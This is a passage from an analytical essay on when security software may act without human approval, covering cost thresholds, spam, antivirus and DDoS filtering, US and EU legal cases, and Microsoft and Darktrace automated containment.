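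So the answer for the server depends almost entirely on *D* and *W*, and few hospitals could estimate either to within a factor of ten. Lee and colleagues warn that expressing every such cost in dollars usually misleads, and recommend comparing rough magnitudes instead. That comparison is enough to settle the spam case but not the server case.

### Speed and volume

The formula gives two separate reasons to automate, speed and volume. Speed matters when *D* is large compared with *W*, because waiting is then too dangerous. Volume matters when *r* is close to *W*, because checking then costs about as much as the mistakes it prevents. The case for automatic flood filtering rests on speed alone, since its threshold would hardly change if checking were free, whereas spam filtering is automated only because of volume, since waiting does no damage. Phalanx is automated for speed, like the flood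 filter, because a navy could easily have an officer judge each missile if there were time.

Estimates of how long a check takes vary widely. Participants in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) spent 16 to 21 seconds on each simulated alarm. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), which tested an AI assistant for investigating alerts, people without the assistant took about three minutes. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) uses a rate of 12 alerts an hour, or five minutes each. At $60 an hour, *r* is between 26 cents and $5.

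Erbacher calculated the false alarms for a large network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day. Software that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets would produce about 443,000 false alarms an hour, and checking them would take nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. This exaggerates the problem, because it counts each flagged packet as a separate alarm and real products group them. But even if grouping cut the number a thousandfold, a single product would still need 37 analysts per shift.

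High volume can also make a slow threat urgent. Suppose five analysts together clear 60 alarms an hour and 100 arrive. After eight hours, 320 alarms are waiting, and a new one will wait more than five hours. *D* then includes five hours of damage, even though the check itself takes five minutes. Yue and Çakanyildirim (2007), in *Intrusion Prevention in Information Systems*, modeled this and found that whether a company should block without investigating depends on how fast alarms pile up and how fast staff can clear them, as well as on the cost of the damage.

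An attacker can create such a backlog on purpose. Lee and colleagues point out that an overloaded response team may have to raise its thresholds and so ignore real attacks. *CORTEX* (2025) cites the breach at the American retailer Target, which had received alerts from its security vendor but was overwhelmed by irrelevant ones.

### Many errors at once

The rule treats each alarm separately, but a faulty signature can cause the same error on every computer that receives it, as McAfee's and Microsoft's did. Suppose an organization has 10,000 computers, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance per day of a wrong quarantine that a technician must repair. If the errors are independent, technicians repair about one computer a day. If a faulty update causes the error on every computer at once, all 10,000 need repair on the same day, once every 27 years on average.

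The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but *W* differs. If the technicians can repair 500 computers a day, the average computer is out of use for about ten days instead of one. If each day out of use costs $50, *W* rises from $50 to $500, and the threshold for a suspect file rises from 8% to about 50%.

Correlation also makes checking much cheaper. One analyst who examines the faulty signature can settle all 10,000 alarms, so *r* falls to a fraction of a cent per alarm and volume is no longer a reason to skip the check. Antivirus software could reasonably quarantine files by itself as long as each signature matches at a normal rate, and wait for a person when a new one suddenly matches on thousands of machines. But a real outbreak would look the same at first, and in that case every minute of waiting would be expensive.

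Requiring two detectors to agree before acting helps much less if they make the same mistakes. In their analysis of paired detectors, Ulvila and Gaffney assume that the errors are independent. Under that assumption, in a calculation like Axelsson's, two detectors that each have 99% detection and a 0.1% false-positive rate would together wrongly flag only one harmless event in a million. The share of alarms that are correct would rise from 9% to 99%. If the second detector repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms, the share is about 50%. If it repeats all of them, as might happen with two antivirus products that use the same engine, the share stays near 9%.

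### When the reviewer is wrong

The formula also assumes that the person who checks an alarm always gets it right. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), researchers showed 12 employees of a security operations center real alarms from their own workplace. They decided correctly in 83% of cases but could rarely give a correct justification. In the *ContextBuddy* test, people without the assistant judged 65% of alerts correctly, and none of them recognized the false positives.

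If a reviewer recognizes only a share *s* of false alarms, checking first prevents only that share of wrong blocks, and the threshold becomes

(*sW* − *r*) / (*D* + *sW*).

For the hospital server, a reviewer who catches half of the false alarms lowers the threshold from 67% to 50%. If the reviewer approves everything, *s* is zero and the threshold is negative, because asking only adds delay. Reviewers who dismiss real attacks lower the threshold further, because those attacks run their full course. Careless review is therefore a reason to automate or to improve the review process.

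Axelsson was too certain that frequent false alarms make reviewers careless. In a controlled experiment, 52 volunteers, recruited mostly through a university, reviewed alarms about users who seemed to log in from two distant cities too quickly to have travelled between them. In one group, 50% of the alarms were false, and in the other, 86%. Of the alarms that participants passed on for investigation, a median of 80% were real in the first group and 33% in the second.

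Most of that drop again comes from the base rate. A reviewer exactly as skilled as the first group would have fallen to about 39% on the second group's alarms. Both groups made the right decision about three quarters of the time, and the difference in how many real attacks they caught was not statistically significant. The second group took 40% longer, so frequent false alarms clearly raised *r*. But the sessions lasted only an hour, so they provide little evidence about what happens after months of this work. Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts under sustained pressure skim alarms by severity and suppress whole categories of them.

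Automatic action still depends partly on how good the reviewers are, because someone has to decide which blocks to undo. If the same overworked team handles the complaints, wrong blocks last longer and *W* rises too.

### Who pays, and what nobody can undo

The person who sets the threshold may not bear the costs. Suppose an outside security company monitors the hospital's server and would bear only a tenth of the cost of a wrong isolation, perhaps through a reduced fee. For the company, *W* is $10,000, so it would isolate the server whenever *p* exceeded 16.5%, instead of 67%. A hospital manager who would take the blame for an outage but only a tenth of the blame for a break-in would wait until *p* exceeded 95%, so the two could disagree about the same alarm even if both calculated correctly.

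The harm false alarms do to users is easy to overlook. Ulvila and Gaffney count the slower service users get during an investigation as part of the cost of a false alarm, but call it less obvious than the investigator's time. Lee and colleagues suggest that wrongly terminating a connection can do as much damage as a denial-of-service attack on the same machine, because a legitimate user loses access either way.

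The cost of a wrong block, *W*, also depends on how soon somebody notices it. A block that costs $10 an hour costs $10 if the user complains and has it lifted after an hour, but $1,680 if nobody notices for a week. A defender who estimates *W* only from complaints will set the threshold for blocking too low, because the longest-lasting mistakes may produce no complaints.

Some harm remains after the block ends. Suppose one wrong isolation in 100 delays treatment and causes a permanent injury that the hospital values at $10 million. That adds an average of $100,000 to *W* and raises the threshold from 67% to 80%. A hospital that refuses to put a price on such an injury cannot use the formula, and might instead limit which servers the software may isolate. But a successful attack can also delay treatment, and nobody can take back stolen medical records, so irreversible harm can raise *D* as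 well as *W* and does not always favor asking first.

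## Why automation was accepted in these three uses

A defender could use the threshold formula to decide when software should act without human approval, but probably few ever did. Network operators, antivirus vendors and mail providers automated their defenses over several decades, and people came to accept the result. Acceptance here means that operators leave the automation on in ordinary use and that nobody with the power to forbid it requires approval for each incident. The people whose messages or programs it blocks may still object.

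Seven conditions might explain this acceptance:

- speed: the attack does its damage before a person could decide what to do;
- volume: there are more cases than the available staff could review;
- recognizability: software can tell hostile items from harmless ones by features that an attacker cannot cheaply change;
- local effect: the defense acts only on the defender's own property, or on property whose owner has agreed;
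- reversibility: somebody can undo a mistaken action at little cost;
- feedback: people who could correct a mistake learn of it quickly;
- settled liability: everyone knows in advance who will pay for a mistake.

A condition is necessary if people never accept automation without it, and sufficient if it is enough by itself for people to accept automation. One accepted defense that lacks the condition shows that it is not necessary. A response that meets the condition but still usually waits for a person's decision, such as cutting a suspect computer off from its network, shows that it is not sufficient. Three defenses cannot prove that a condition is necessary, because a fourth might be accepted without it.

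### Speed and volume

Automation can be accepted without a need for speed, as email filtering was, since spam does no damage while it waits in a queue. A need for speed is also not enough to get automation accepted. When an intruder is about to encrypt a server's files, the defender has a strong reason to isolate the server at once, but organizations still hesitate to let software do it. Even navies keep Phalanx in automatic mode only some of the time.

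Volume explains spam filtering much better, but a single missile or 35-second flood can justify automation even when volume is low. Volume alone also doesn't lead to automatic action. Security operations centers have more alerts than their analysts can check, but so few reflect true attacks that automatically blocking something after every alert would do more harm than the attackers. When reviewers are scarce, asking a person is impractical, but the defender can still choose to do nothing.

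All three defenses, like point defense, face threats that are either too fast or too numerous for people to check each one before acting. That automation was accepted under these conditions almost follows by logic, because if competent people had time to check every case, checking first would prevent most mistakes with little drawback.

Antivirus software on a home computer rarely raises an alarm, and the owner is sitting at the screen when it does, but people who can judge the alarm are scarce. Suppose a vendor protects 500 million computers, each raises one alarm a month, and an analyst needs five minutes for each alarm. The vendor would need about 260,000 full-time analysts, so in practice only the owner can review the alarm.

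Vendors took the decision to act away from owners in steps. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes a ten-level scale that matches these steps. At level 5, the computer acts if a person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the action. At level 7, the computer acts and then reports, and at level 8 it reports only if asked. Early antivirus programs were at about level 5, Microsoft Security Essentials with its ten-minute wait was at level 6, and Defender is normally at level 7. A junk folder is at about level 8, because recipients learn what is in it only by looking.

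For air traffic control, the three researchers recommended high levels of automation only for low-risk decisions, where risk is the probability of an error multiplied by the severity of its consequences. Junk mail filtering meets this condition because its mistakes do little harm. For other decisions, the computer should suggest an action but not carry it out. They accepted more automation where a person has no time to respond, which applies to Phalanx.

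### Recognizing the threat

Operators have automated blackholing even though it does not separate hostile traffic from harmless traffic, so a defense does not need to make that distinction to be accepted.

An operator may only have to recognize that some attack is under way, which is easy in a large flood, and at least some operators probably tolerate mistakes even about that. Both studies of blackholing found many blocks with no visible attack, and attacks that the researchers could not observe probably don't account for all of them.

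Easy recognition is not sufficient, because some recognizable threats, such as a simple port scan, are not worth a response.

How reliably software must recognize a threat depends on how common threats are among the things it examines and how much harm a mistake does. A mail filter can misjudge some newsletters because each mistake does little harm. Phalanx doesn't need to tell friend from foe if its operator turns on automatic fire only when most approaching objects are likely to be missiles.

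### Whose property, and whose loss

All three defenses act on property that belongs to the defender or to someone who agreed to the protection. A scrubbing service filters traffic for customers who hired it, antivirus software works on its user's computer, and a mail provider moves messages within mailboxes it runs. Consent can be minimal, as it is for antivirus software that comes with Windows, but the owner can usually turn the software off or replace it.

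Blackholing reaches furthest beyond the operator's own network, because the operator asks other networks to discard traffic. But the request covers only traffic to the operator's own addresses, and the other networks can refuse it, as many did at the internet exchange that Nawrocki and colleagues studied.

Local effect is therefore the best candidate for a necessary condition for acceptance, at least for civilian software. The condition does not hold for weapons. Phalanx fires into airspace that other people use, and a mistake can kill outsiders, as the Patriot battery's mistake did in 2003. Unlike a mail provider, a warship has a state's authority to use force beyond its own hull.

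Owning a system gives the defender a right to act on it but does little to limit who gets hurt. When Gmail diverts a campaign's fundraising appeal, it moves a message within Google's own system, but the campaign loses the donation. When an antivirus program quarantines a new application, the developer may lose a customer. Neither the campaign nor the developer agreed to the filtering.

A local effect is also not enough to make automation acceptable. A hospital that isolates its own server acts only on its own property, but its staff would still want to be asked first.

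### Undoing mistakes, and noticing them

Users can restore a quarantined file or retrieve a message from the junk folder, which makes mistakes less harmful. But reversibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for automation to be accepted. Navies automate point defense even though they cannot restore an aircraft shot down by mistake, and organizations hesitate to let software isolate a server even though an administrator can easily reconnect it.

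Acceptance did not require quick feedback about wrong blocks either. Antivirus vendors get a fair amount of it, since developers complain when their programs disappear and laboratories publish counts of false alarms. Mail providers get less, and operators of flood filters may get very little, which helps explain why some forgotten blackholes lasted for months.

In all three uses, people notice missed attacks much more easily than wrong blocks. When the defense misses an attack, the website goes down, the inbox fills with spam, or the files no longer open. Wrong blocks are nearly invisible, which makes the defense look better than it is and may have helped people accept automation. The imbalance also gives vendors a reason to block too much.

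### American law: from broad immunity to questions of motive

US courts gave online services a reason not to filter. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe, which did not screen the content it carried, was not responsible for it. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, which did screen its message boards, was responsible for what it missed. Congress overruled the second decision in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, according to *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2019), an opinion of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

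Section 230(c)(2)(A) shields a service from civil liability when it voluntarily and in good faith restricts material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Subparagraph (B) shields companies that give others the technical means to restrict such material, and does not mention good faith. A mail provider that filters messages on its own servers would naturally rely on (A), and a maker of antivirus software on (B). Dropping a flood of meaningless packets fits the wording less easily, since the victim objects more to the volume of traffic than to its content.

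The Ninth Circuit held in *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009) that the immunity covers makers of security software. Zango gave people free videos, games and music if they installed a program that showed them advertisements. Kaspersky's software classified the program as adware, a kind of malware. Zango said that users who clicked "Allow" to download it anyway then saw a second message saying the file would not be written. Existing customers allegedly got repeated warnings that they could not turn off, until they gave up and let Kaspersky block the program. Zango added that McAfee, Symantec and Webroot let users ignore their warnings.

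The judges held that Kaspersky was immune whether or not users could override the block. Users had chosen to install Kaspersky's software, and if they were unhappy with it they could remove it and buy a less restrictive product. Section 230 protects companies that give multiple users access to a server, and Kaspersky qualified because its customers downloaded new malware definitions from its servers. The judges accepted that a vendor who sent out updates on CDs might not qualify.

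Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but saw a weakness in relying on competition. Users who do not know that their software is blocking something will not switch to another product or complain to the company being blocked. Fisher gave the example of a web browser that quietly removed sites critical of its maker from search results. Zango, by contrast, had learned of the problem from its users' complaints.

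For the next ten years, makers of such software had almost unlimited immunity for their filtering decisions, according to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Restricts Immunity for Filtering Objectionable Content*. A case between two sellers of security software, Malwarebytes and Enigma, ended this. In October 2016 Malwarebytes changed its criteria for "potentially unwanted programs", and its products began to quarantine two of Enigma's programs. Enigma sued two days later, claiming that the change was retaliation for its lawsuit against a website that earned commissions from Malwarebytes. Malwarebytes said that Enigma's programs used deceptive tactics to scare people into buying them.

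Enigma also claimed that quarantine was hard to reverse. According to the complaint, as described in the Northern District of California's *Enigma Software Group USA LLC v. Malwarebytes Inc* (2024), a user could click "Restore" in the quarantine window, but Malwarebytes quarantined the program again at the next launch. Enigma responded with an installer that disabled Malwarebytes' products, and Malwarebytes then blocked Enigma's websites as malicious.

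The trial court dismissed the case in 2017, relying on *Zango*. The Ninth Circuit reversed it 2–1 in 2019, holding that a company has no immunity when it blocks a competitor's program for anticompetitive reasons. The majority noted that one stated aim of Section 230 is to preserve a competitive market. The decision did not affect most filtering, and the majority thought that spam, malware and adware could still count as "otherwise objectionable". Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented because the text makes no exception for competitors. She argued that if Congress had written the law too broadly, it was not the court's job to correct it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

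The trial court dismissed the suit again in 2021, this time because it regarded the labels as opinions. The Ninth Circuit majority in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2023) held that "malicious" and "threat" are statements of fact when a security company applies them to a competitor's software, so they can amount to false advertising. It found "potentially unwanted program" too vague to be a statement of fact. Judge Patrick Bumatay warned in dissent that security companies could now be liable if a court later disagreed with how they classified a program.

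In June 2024 the Northern District of California let the remaining claims go forward. One reason was that the warnings allegedly appeared during a free trial, next to an "Upgrade Now" button, which made them look more like advertising. In these rulings, the courts assumed Enigma's allegations were true and did not decide whether Malwarebytes acted to harm a competitor.

In *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*, Goldman predicts that security vendors will probably never again flag another vendor's product, even when it deserves it. Goldman was counsel for law professors who filed a brief in the case, and is not a neutral observer. The prediction is plausible, but it is about which programs vendors will block, not whether their software will ask for approval first. All the rulings depended on why Malwarebytes chose its criteria and what words it displayed. Nobody argued that a person should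 have approved each quarantine. The courts looked for responsibility in the standing authorization, where the human decision was made.

Settled liability helped automation gain acceptance but was not necessary. Antivirus programs and spam filters were in wide use well before *Zango*. After the 2019 ruling made the law less certain, AV-Comparatives' recent tests suggest that vendors did not go back to asking users before acting. Settled liability is also not sufficient, because a hospital that isolates its own server knows who will bear the loss, and that alone does not make automatic isolation acceptable.

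### European law: blocking while the threat lasts

By contrast, the European Union's open internet regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2015/2120* (2015), requires internet access providers to treat all traffic equally. They may block particular content or services for only three reasons, one of which is to protect the security of the network, the services that run over it or users' equipment. Even then, they may block only as necessary and "only for as long as necessary". The rule covers a broadband company that blocks a botnet's addresses, but not an antivirus vendor or a mail service.

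*Guideline on assessing security measures in the context of Article 3(3)* (Vytogiannni and Dekker, 2018), published by the EU's cybersecurity agency for national regulators, includes guidelines on how automatic defense fits this rule. The guidelines come from BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, and allow a provider to monitor its network for threats continuously, as long as it starts blocking only when it detects a concrete one. This is a legal form of standing authorization, and the passage does not require a person to approve each block. BEREC also warned that, because security is such a broad concept, providers could use it as an excuse to get around the regulation.

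Vytogianni and Dekker recommend that regulators judge a block by how serious the risk is, how much the block reduces it, how much harmless traffic it stops and whether such blocks are common practice in the industry. They stress that a block that is justified during a large attack can become disproportionate later. An access provider would have trouble justifying one of the forgotten blackholes by these criteria.

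In January 2026 the European Commission proposed moving the open internet rules into a broader Digital Networks Act, according to the Czech regulator CTU's *Today, the European Commission published a proposal for a Regulation* (2026). The digital rights group epicenter.works objects that the proposal drops 18 of the 19 recitals (introductory paragraphs that guide how courts read a law), according to Tech Policy Press' *EU's Digital Networks Act Leaves Big Tech Untouched, Sparks Net Neutrality Concerns*. This could matter for security blocking because the instruction to interpret exceptions to the rules strictly is in a recital.

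American law leaves most mistaken blocks to the market, while European law lets a regulator ask an internet access provider to justify them. Operators automated blocking under both, so acceptance did not depend on a particular rule about who is responsible for mistakes.

### Trust, necessity and people with little voice

People may have come to trust these defenses because they had a good record, rather than because they met a list of conditions. John Lee and Katrina See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), argue that trust depends on how well a system performs, how it works and what its designers intended. The best mail filters perform well enough to earn trust. The Enigma dispute was about intention. A security product that blocks a competitor may be just as good at catching malware, but its users have less reason to trust it.

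However, few people could have examined the record, since wrong blocks of traffic and mail mostly go unnoticed. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also warned that people who work with very reliable automation stop checking it and miss its failures. A lack of complaints may therefore reflect inattention more than earned trust. Even after the disasters caused by McAfee's and CrowdStrike's faulty updates, customers did not generally start approving each action. A good record probably influences which product people buy more than whether they accept automation.

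Necessity is a stronger explanation. Nobody could review every message that Gmail blocks, or approve a filter for a flood that ends within seconds. But Google could have delivered all the spam and left users to delete it, just as security centers leave most of their alerts uninvestigated. Necessity explains why no person is asked, but not why software acts instead of doing nothing. Software is also allowed to act because a typical mistake does little harm and the defender has the right to act on its own property.

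A less flattering explanation is that vendors set the defaults, and their mistakes harm people who have little say, such as small software developers and the customers of network operators that use blackholing.

If this explanation is right, people with more influence should get better treatment, and to some extent they do. After years of complaints from Republican campaigns, Google let verified political senders of both parties avoid its usual spam filtering. Enigma could afford a decade of litigation and won an exception to the immunity that will mostly help other security companies. The developer on Microsoft's forum who could not submit a quarantined file had no such options.

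However, faulty updates have also hit influential organizations, including hospitals, universities and a large airline. They had reason to demand better testing, but they too would have struggled to review every action. Most email recipients also want a spam filter, regardless of who chose the default. Influence therefore explains which mistakes persist and who gets an exemption better than it explains why automation exists.

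### The three defenses beside point defense

Point defense meets the conditions in a different combination, and its position on liability is the least familiar part. The US government and its contractors have broad protection from lawsuits over combat. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the court that later decided *Zango* rejected a suit by families of people killed when the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The families had sued the government and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis air defense system. An officer had approved that shot, so the protection does not depend on whether a person or a machine decides to fire. The United States later paid compensation without admitting liability.

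| Condition | DDoS filtering | Antivirus quarantine | Email filtering | Point defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Yes, most attacks end within minutes | Often | No | Yes, seconds |
| Volume | Yes | Yes, across all customers | Yes | Only in a saturation attack |
| Recognizability | High for floods of raw packets, lower for web requests | High for known files, lower for new ones | High for bulk spam, disputed for unwanted mail | High for fast incoming objects, but not for friend or foe |
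| Local effect | Mostly; blackholing relies on other networks | Yes, though developers can lose customers | Yes, though senders can lose money | No, it can kill outsiders |
| Reversibility | Mostly, but lost service is gone | Usually, except for critical system files | Usually, unless the message was urgent | No |
| Feedback on wrong actions | Poor | Fairly good | Poor | Often quick, but too late for the victims |
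| Settled liability | Partly | Mostly in the US, except for blocking competitors | Mostly in the US | Mostly in the US, through protection from lawsuits |

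## Responses that still usually wait for a person

Many organizations that let software block a flood of traffic or divert an email still want a person to decide before it disconnects a server, suspends an employee's account or patches a critical system. Almost none let it attack someone else's computer.

### Why many operators left blocking switched off

An intrusion detection system examines a copy of a network's traffic and raises an alert when something matches a signature or looks unusual. Around 2000, vendors began selling intrusion prevention systems, which use similar methods but sit in the path of the traffic, so they can drop an attack before it reaches its target. In 2003 the research firm Gartner called intrusion detection a market failure and advised companies to buy firewalls that block attacks instead of detection systems.

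Many companies bought prevention systems but left blocking turned off or enabled it for only a few signatures. In the earlier example of a million events, the software raised 99 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If it only raises alerts, the false ones waste an analyst's time, but if it blocks, it interrupts about 1,000 legitimate connections to stop 99 attacks. A prevention system that crashes can also take the network down, unless the operator has set it to let traffic through unchecked.

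Vendors responded by making blocking more selective. A 2007 guide from NIST, the US standards agency, describes a simulation mode in which the system only records what it would have blocked. An administrator can run it for a few weeks, remove the signatures that catch legitimate traffic and turn on blocking for the rest. This approach works best against attacks with distinctive code. Unusual behavior, such as an employee copying far more files than normal, is harder to block because there is often a good reason for it.

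Attackers can also use automatic blocking against the company it protects. If the system blocks every address that appears to send an attack, an attacker can forge packets that seem to come from the company's bank, and the system will block the bank. Similarly, many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows a username can lock that user out. People have put up with this for decades, probably because many of these locks expire within minutes.

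### Cutting off a computer or an account

Once an intruder is inside a network, the defender can isolate the computers the intruder is using or suspend the stolen accounts. Both responses stop legitimate work along with the attack, so people hesitate to automate them.

However, Booker and Musman (2020) argue in *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response* that analysts' rushed reactions can do more harm than the attack. They modeled a network with four machines that an attacker could take over. At each step the defender could reset one of two intermediate machines, reset everything or do nothing. The model deducted 30 or 50 points for a reset and 800 for the loss of a target machine.

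Even in this small problem, the best choice depended on a long sequence of earlier readings when the sensors raised some false alarms and the attacker often waited before moving. For some versions, a complete diagram of the best strategy had more than 100,000 nodes. No analyst could work out such a strategy during an attack. But the software's answer is only as good as the costs people give it, and Booker and Musman chose theirs "somewhat arbitrarily".

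### How Microsoft and Darktrace automate containment

Microsoft introduced automatic attack disruption, a feature of its Defender products for businesses, in 2023. Suppose an employee types a password into a phishing page, and someone then logs in to the employee's account from an unfamiliar place, connects to a file server and starts renaming files. Each event could be innocent. According to Microsoft, Defender combines signals from email, accounts, computers and cloud applications into a single incident, identifies the computers and accounts the attacker controls, and acts against them.

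It has four main ways to do so:

- **Contain a device:** other computers that run Defender refuse to communicate with the suspect one, which need not have Defender installed.
- **Isolate a device:** the suspect computer cuts nearly all of its own connections, except those to Microsoft's security services.
- **Contain a user:** computers that run Defender restrict what the account can do on them, but the account itself stays active.
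- **Disable a user:** the organization's login system suspends the account.

Automatic isolation, the newest of these, became available as a preview in May 2026 and works only on ordinary workstations, according to *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* on the security blog trackr.live. On critical servers, such as the domain controllers that check employees' passwords, Microsoft Defender blocks only particular ports and directions of traffic. Isolating a domain controller by mistake could stop everyone from logging in, whereas a mistake on a workstation affects one employee. The blog infers that cutting off a critical server completely would be worse than letting the attack continue briefly.

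Staff can release a device or account from the incident page, and isolation expires by itself after a set time. Administrators can exclude particular devices, accounts and addresses in advance, although Microsoft advises against it. Releasing a laptop may be harder if it sends all its traffic through a company VPN (an encrypted connection to the office), because isolation can also cut it off from Microsoft's servers. Users of Macs and Linux computers get no message about the isolation, so they may report that the network is broken.

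Darktrace, a British security company, sells a product called Autonomous Response that learns which connections each device normally makes and scores departures from that pattern. When the score is high enough, the software can block one connection, limit the device to its usual behavior or cut it off entirely. These actions expire after a set time, and staff can cancel them sooner. Customers can also require approval for each action, for instance during office hours, and let the software act alone at night, when nobody may be available.

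Limiting a device to its usual behavior makes many false positives nearly harmless, because the employee can continue ordinary work. But it would still interrupt legitimate one-off work, such as moving a company's files to a new server.

### What a 99% threshold means

Microsoft acknowledges that security teams may hesitate to allow automatic action because it can disrupt their business. To address this, it sets a threshold for its containment detectors, which it says have a precision of at least 99%, measured on real customer data. New detectors first run in audit mode, and Microsoft then releases them gradually.

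A 99% threshold is very high under the formula for acting first and reviewing later. If checking costs nothing, acting at once is cheaper as long as a wrong isolation costs less than 99 times the damage an attacker would do during the check. If that damage is $50,000, asking first is better only when a wrong isolation costs more than about $5 million. Wrongly isolating the hospital server in the earlier example cost $100,000, far below that limit.

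However, the figure is Microsoft's own, and it is an average. A company that attackers rarely target, but whose administrators often run unusual scripts, could see much lower precision than one under constant attack. The threshold also doesn't measure how many attacks the software misses, since a vendor can achieve high precision by acting only on the most obvious cases. According to trackr.live, Microsoft has not published an overall false-positive rate.

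Microsoft said in 2025 that attack disruption often contains compromised computers and accounts within an average of three minutes. In its annual security report, Microsoft (2025) described a ransomware attack on a global shipping company that February. Defender disrupted the attack 14 minutes after first observing it, and encryption stopped 68 seconds after it began. These are the vendor's own figures, and a company is likely to publicize its successes. But if they are roughly right, encryption would have run about nine times as long if a person had taken ten minutes to approve the isolation.

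Microsoft (2026) says that Defender can now predict an intruder's next move during an attack and block it in advance. This could stop an attack earlier, but it makes mistakes harder to recognize, because nobody can see what the intruder would have done.

Microsoft leaves less certain judgments to people. One of its AI agents looks for attacks that other detectors missed, but it only raises alerts and does not contain the attacks. Of the agent's 1,088 graded alerts, 80.1% were correct, according to Security Point Break (2026). At that precision, immediate isolation would do less harm overall only if a wrong isolation did less than about four times the damage from waiting. Since the agent typically takes 28 minutes to investigate an incident, a few more minutes for a human check would often make little difference. Project Perception, Microsoft's newer system for finding and fixing security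 problems, also keeps a person in the loop for now, as the analyst Montenegro (2026) notes in *Microsoft’s Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert*.

### When accurate detection still leads to a mistake

More accurate detectors would not prevent every mistake. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, describe a hypothetical case in which software detects a server renaming files in bulk, as ransomware does, and isolates the server. The renaming is part of an approved data migration, and the isolation shuts down a service that customers use. Like the login from abroad in the earlier example, the renaming is a benign trigger, because the software has no information about the migration.

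Kang and colleagues propose that organizations write down what the software may do, to which systems, when and with what kinds of data. They borrow the idea from self-driving cars, which may be allowed to drive themselves only on certain roads or in certain weather. A company might let software isolate test machines during normal operation but require two people to approve isolating a server that customers use. If the software lacks current information about planned maintenance, it can only recommend an action.

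These limits would make standing authorization more precise, but someone has to keep them up to date. Kang and colleagues also want operators to rehearse undoing each action and to measure whether a qualified person can intervene in time. They tested the proposal only on invented scenarios, so it's unclear how well it would work in a busy security center.

Isolation may also fail to end an attack because, like quarantine, it cannot undo the theft of a password. Software can block the computer from which the attacker logged in, but the attacker may have other passwords that the software has not identified. According to *BlueSTAR* (2026), which proposes a design for automatic defense, some threats have no safe automatic remedy, and the software has to detect these cases and pass them to a person.

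### How many organizations let software act alone

Survey results vary widely, partly because the questions differ. The lowest figure for AI acting independently comes from Darktrace's *Cybersecurity Operations*, based on a survey of more than 1,500 security professionals. Of these, 14% said that AI in their security center "can act independently, including taking some remediation actions". Another 70% said it could act with human approval, and 13% said it could only make recommendations.

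The security company Kai surveyed 500 chief information security officers around the world and found that 32% allowed automated remediation without human approval, according to THE Journal's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2026). Much of the survey concerned software vulnerabilities, so "remediation" may often have meant installing a patch. Kai's question could also include simple scripts, unlike Darktrace's, which was only about AI.

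Both companies sell automated security products, so they have an interest in the results. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, is more independent, although vendors sponsor its surveys. In its 2026 AI survey, 39% of respondents had adopted automated incident response, according to *A SOC Leader’s Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey* by Swimlane, which sells automation software. That could include systems in which a person approves each action before software carries it out, so 39% is best read as an upper limit on the share using software that responds without approval. The survey also found that 63% reported significant shortcomings in AI's ability to detect or respond to threats. Some of them may still trust AI with certain tasks, so this result doesn't establish Swimlane's conclusion that only 37% trust AI.

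The answers also depend on who responds. SANS reported that 11% of practitioners in the AI survey called AI mission critical, but only one of the security leaders did. Executives may not know exactly what software their staff allow to act. A separate survey, Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey*, covered 444 people who work in or with security centers. It found that 79% of centers used AI tools but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow.

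None of these survey questions is specifically about whether software may isolate a computer or suspend an account. The surveys may also miss automation built into products. According to trackr.live, Microsoft turns on automatic isolation by default for customers who meet the technical requirements and have set up attack disruption. A security manager could honestly answer that the company's AI tools need approval, forgetting that Defender can act without it. So the surveys suggest that most organizations still require a person's approval first, but they cannot establish how large that majority is.

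Some people say they keep control because they want to understand the software's decisions. In Darktrace's survey, 74% said they were limiting AI's autonomy until its explanations improved, but 89% said they already had good visibility into its reasoning. Either they want better explanations before the software acts than after it raises an alert, or lack of explanation is not their main reason for keeping control.

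### Automatic patching

A patch can close a security hole before anyone attacks it, but a faulty one can stop a computer from working. Phones, browsers and home computers usually install patches automatically. Organizations more often test them first and choose when to install them. In 2018 they took an average of 39 days to patch a vulnerable system, according to figures cited in *Cyber Autonomy* (Ko, 2020).

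At a 2016 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, computer systems found and patched flaws in their own software without human help. Ko argues that installing a patch is harder than writing one, because factories, emergency services and power plants run programs that depend on each other in complicated ways. Operators cannot abruptly shut down the software that controls a nuclear plant to update it.

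Automation is more common where a system is easy to replace. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) says the company automatically patches about three million vulnerabilities a month in containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Engineers can usually start a new copy, check that it works and then shut down the old one. If the new copy fails, they can go back to the old version.

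A series of outages in November 2026 drew attention to the risks of patching. On November 17, a network that the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified communication went offline during maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had not restarted properly after staff patched flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). AI had helped find those flaws, and their discovery led to urgent calls for updates.

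This is weak evidence against automatic patching. Clayton did not say that software had installed the patches without approval, and the NSA described the work as scheduled and routine. Microsoft blamed its own outage that month partly on a hidden defect in a network fix it had been rolling out since the summer, so a slow release did not catch every fault either. The government said it had no indication that the outages were connected or caused by attackers.

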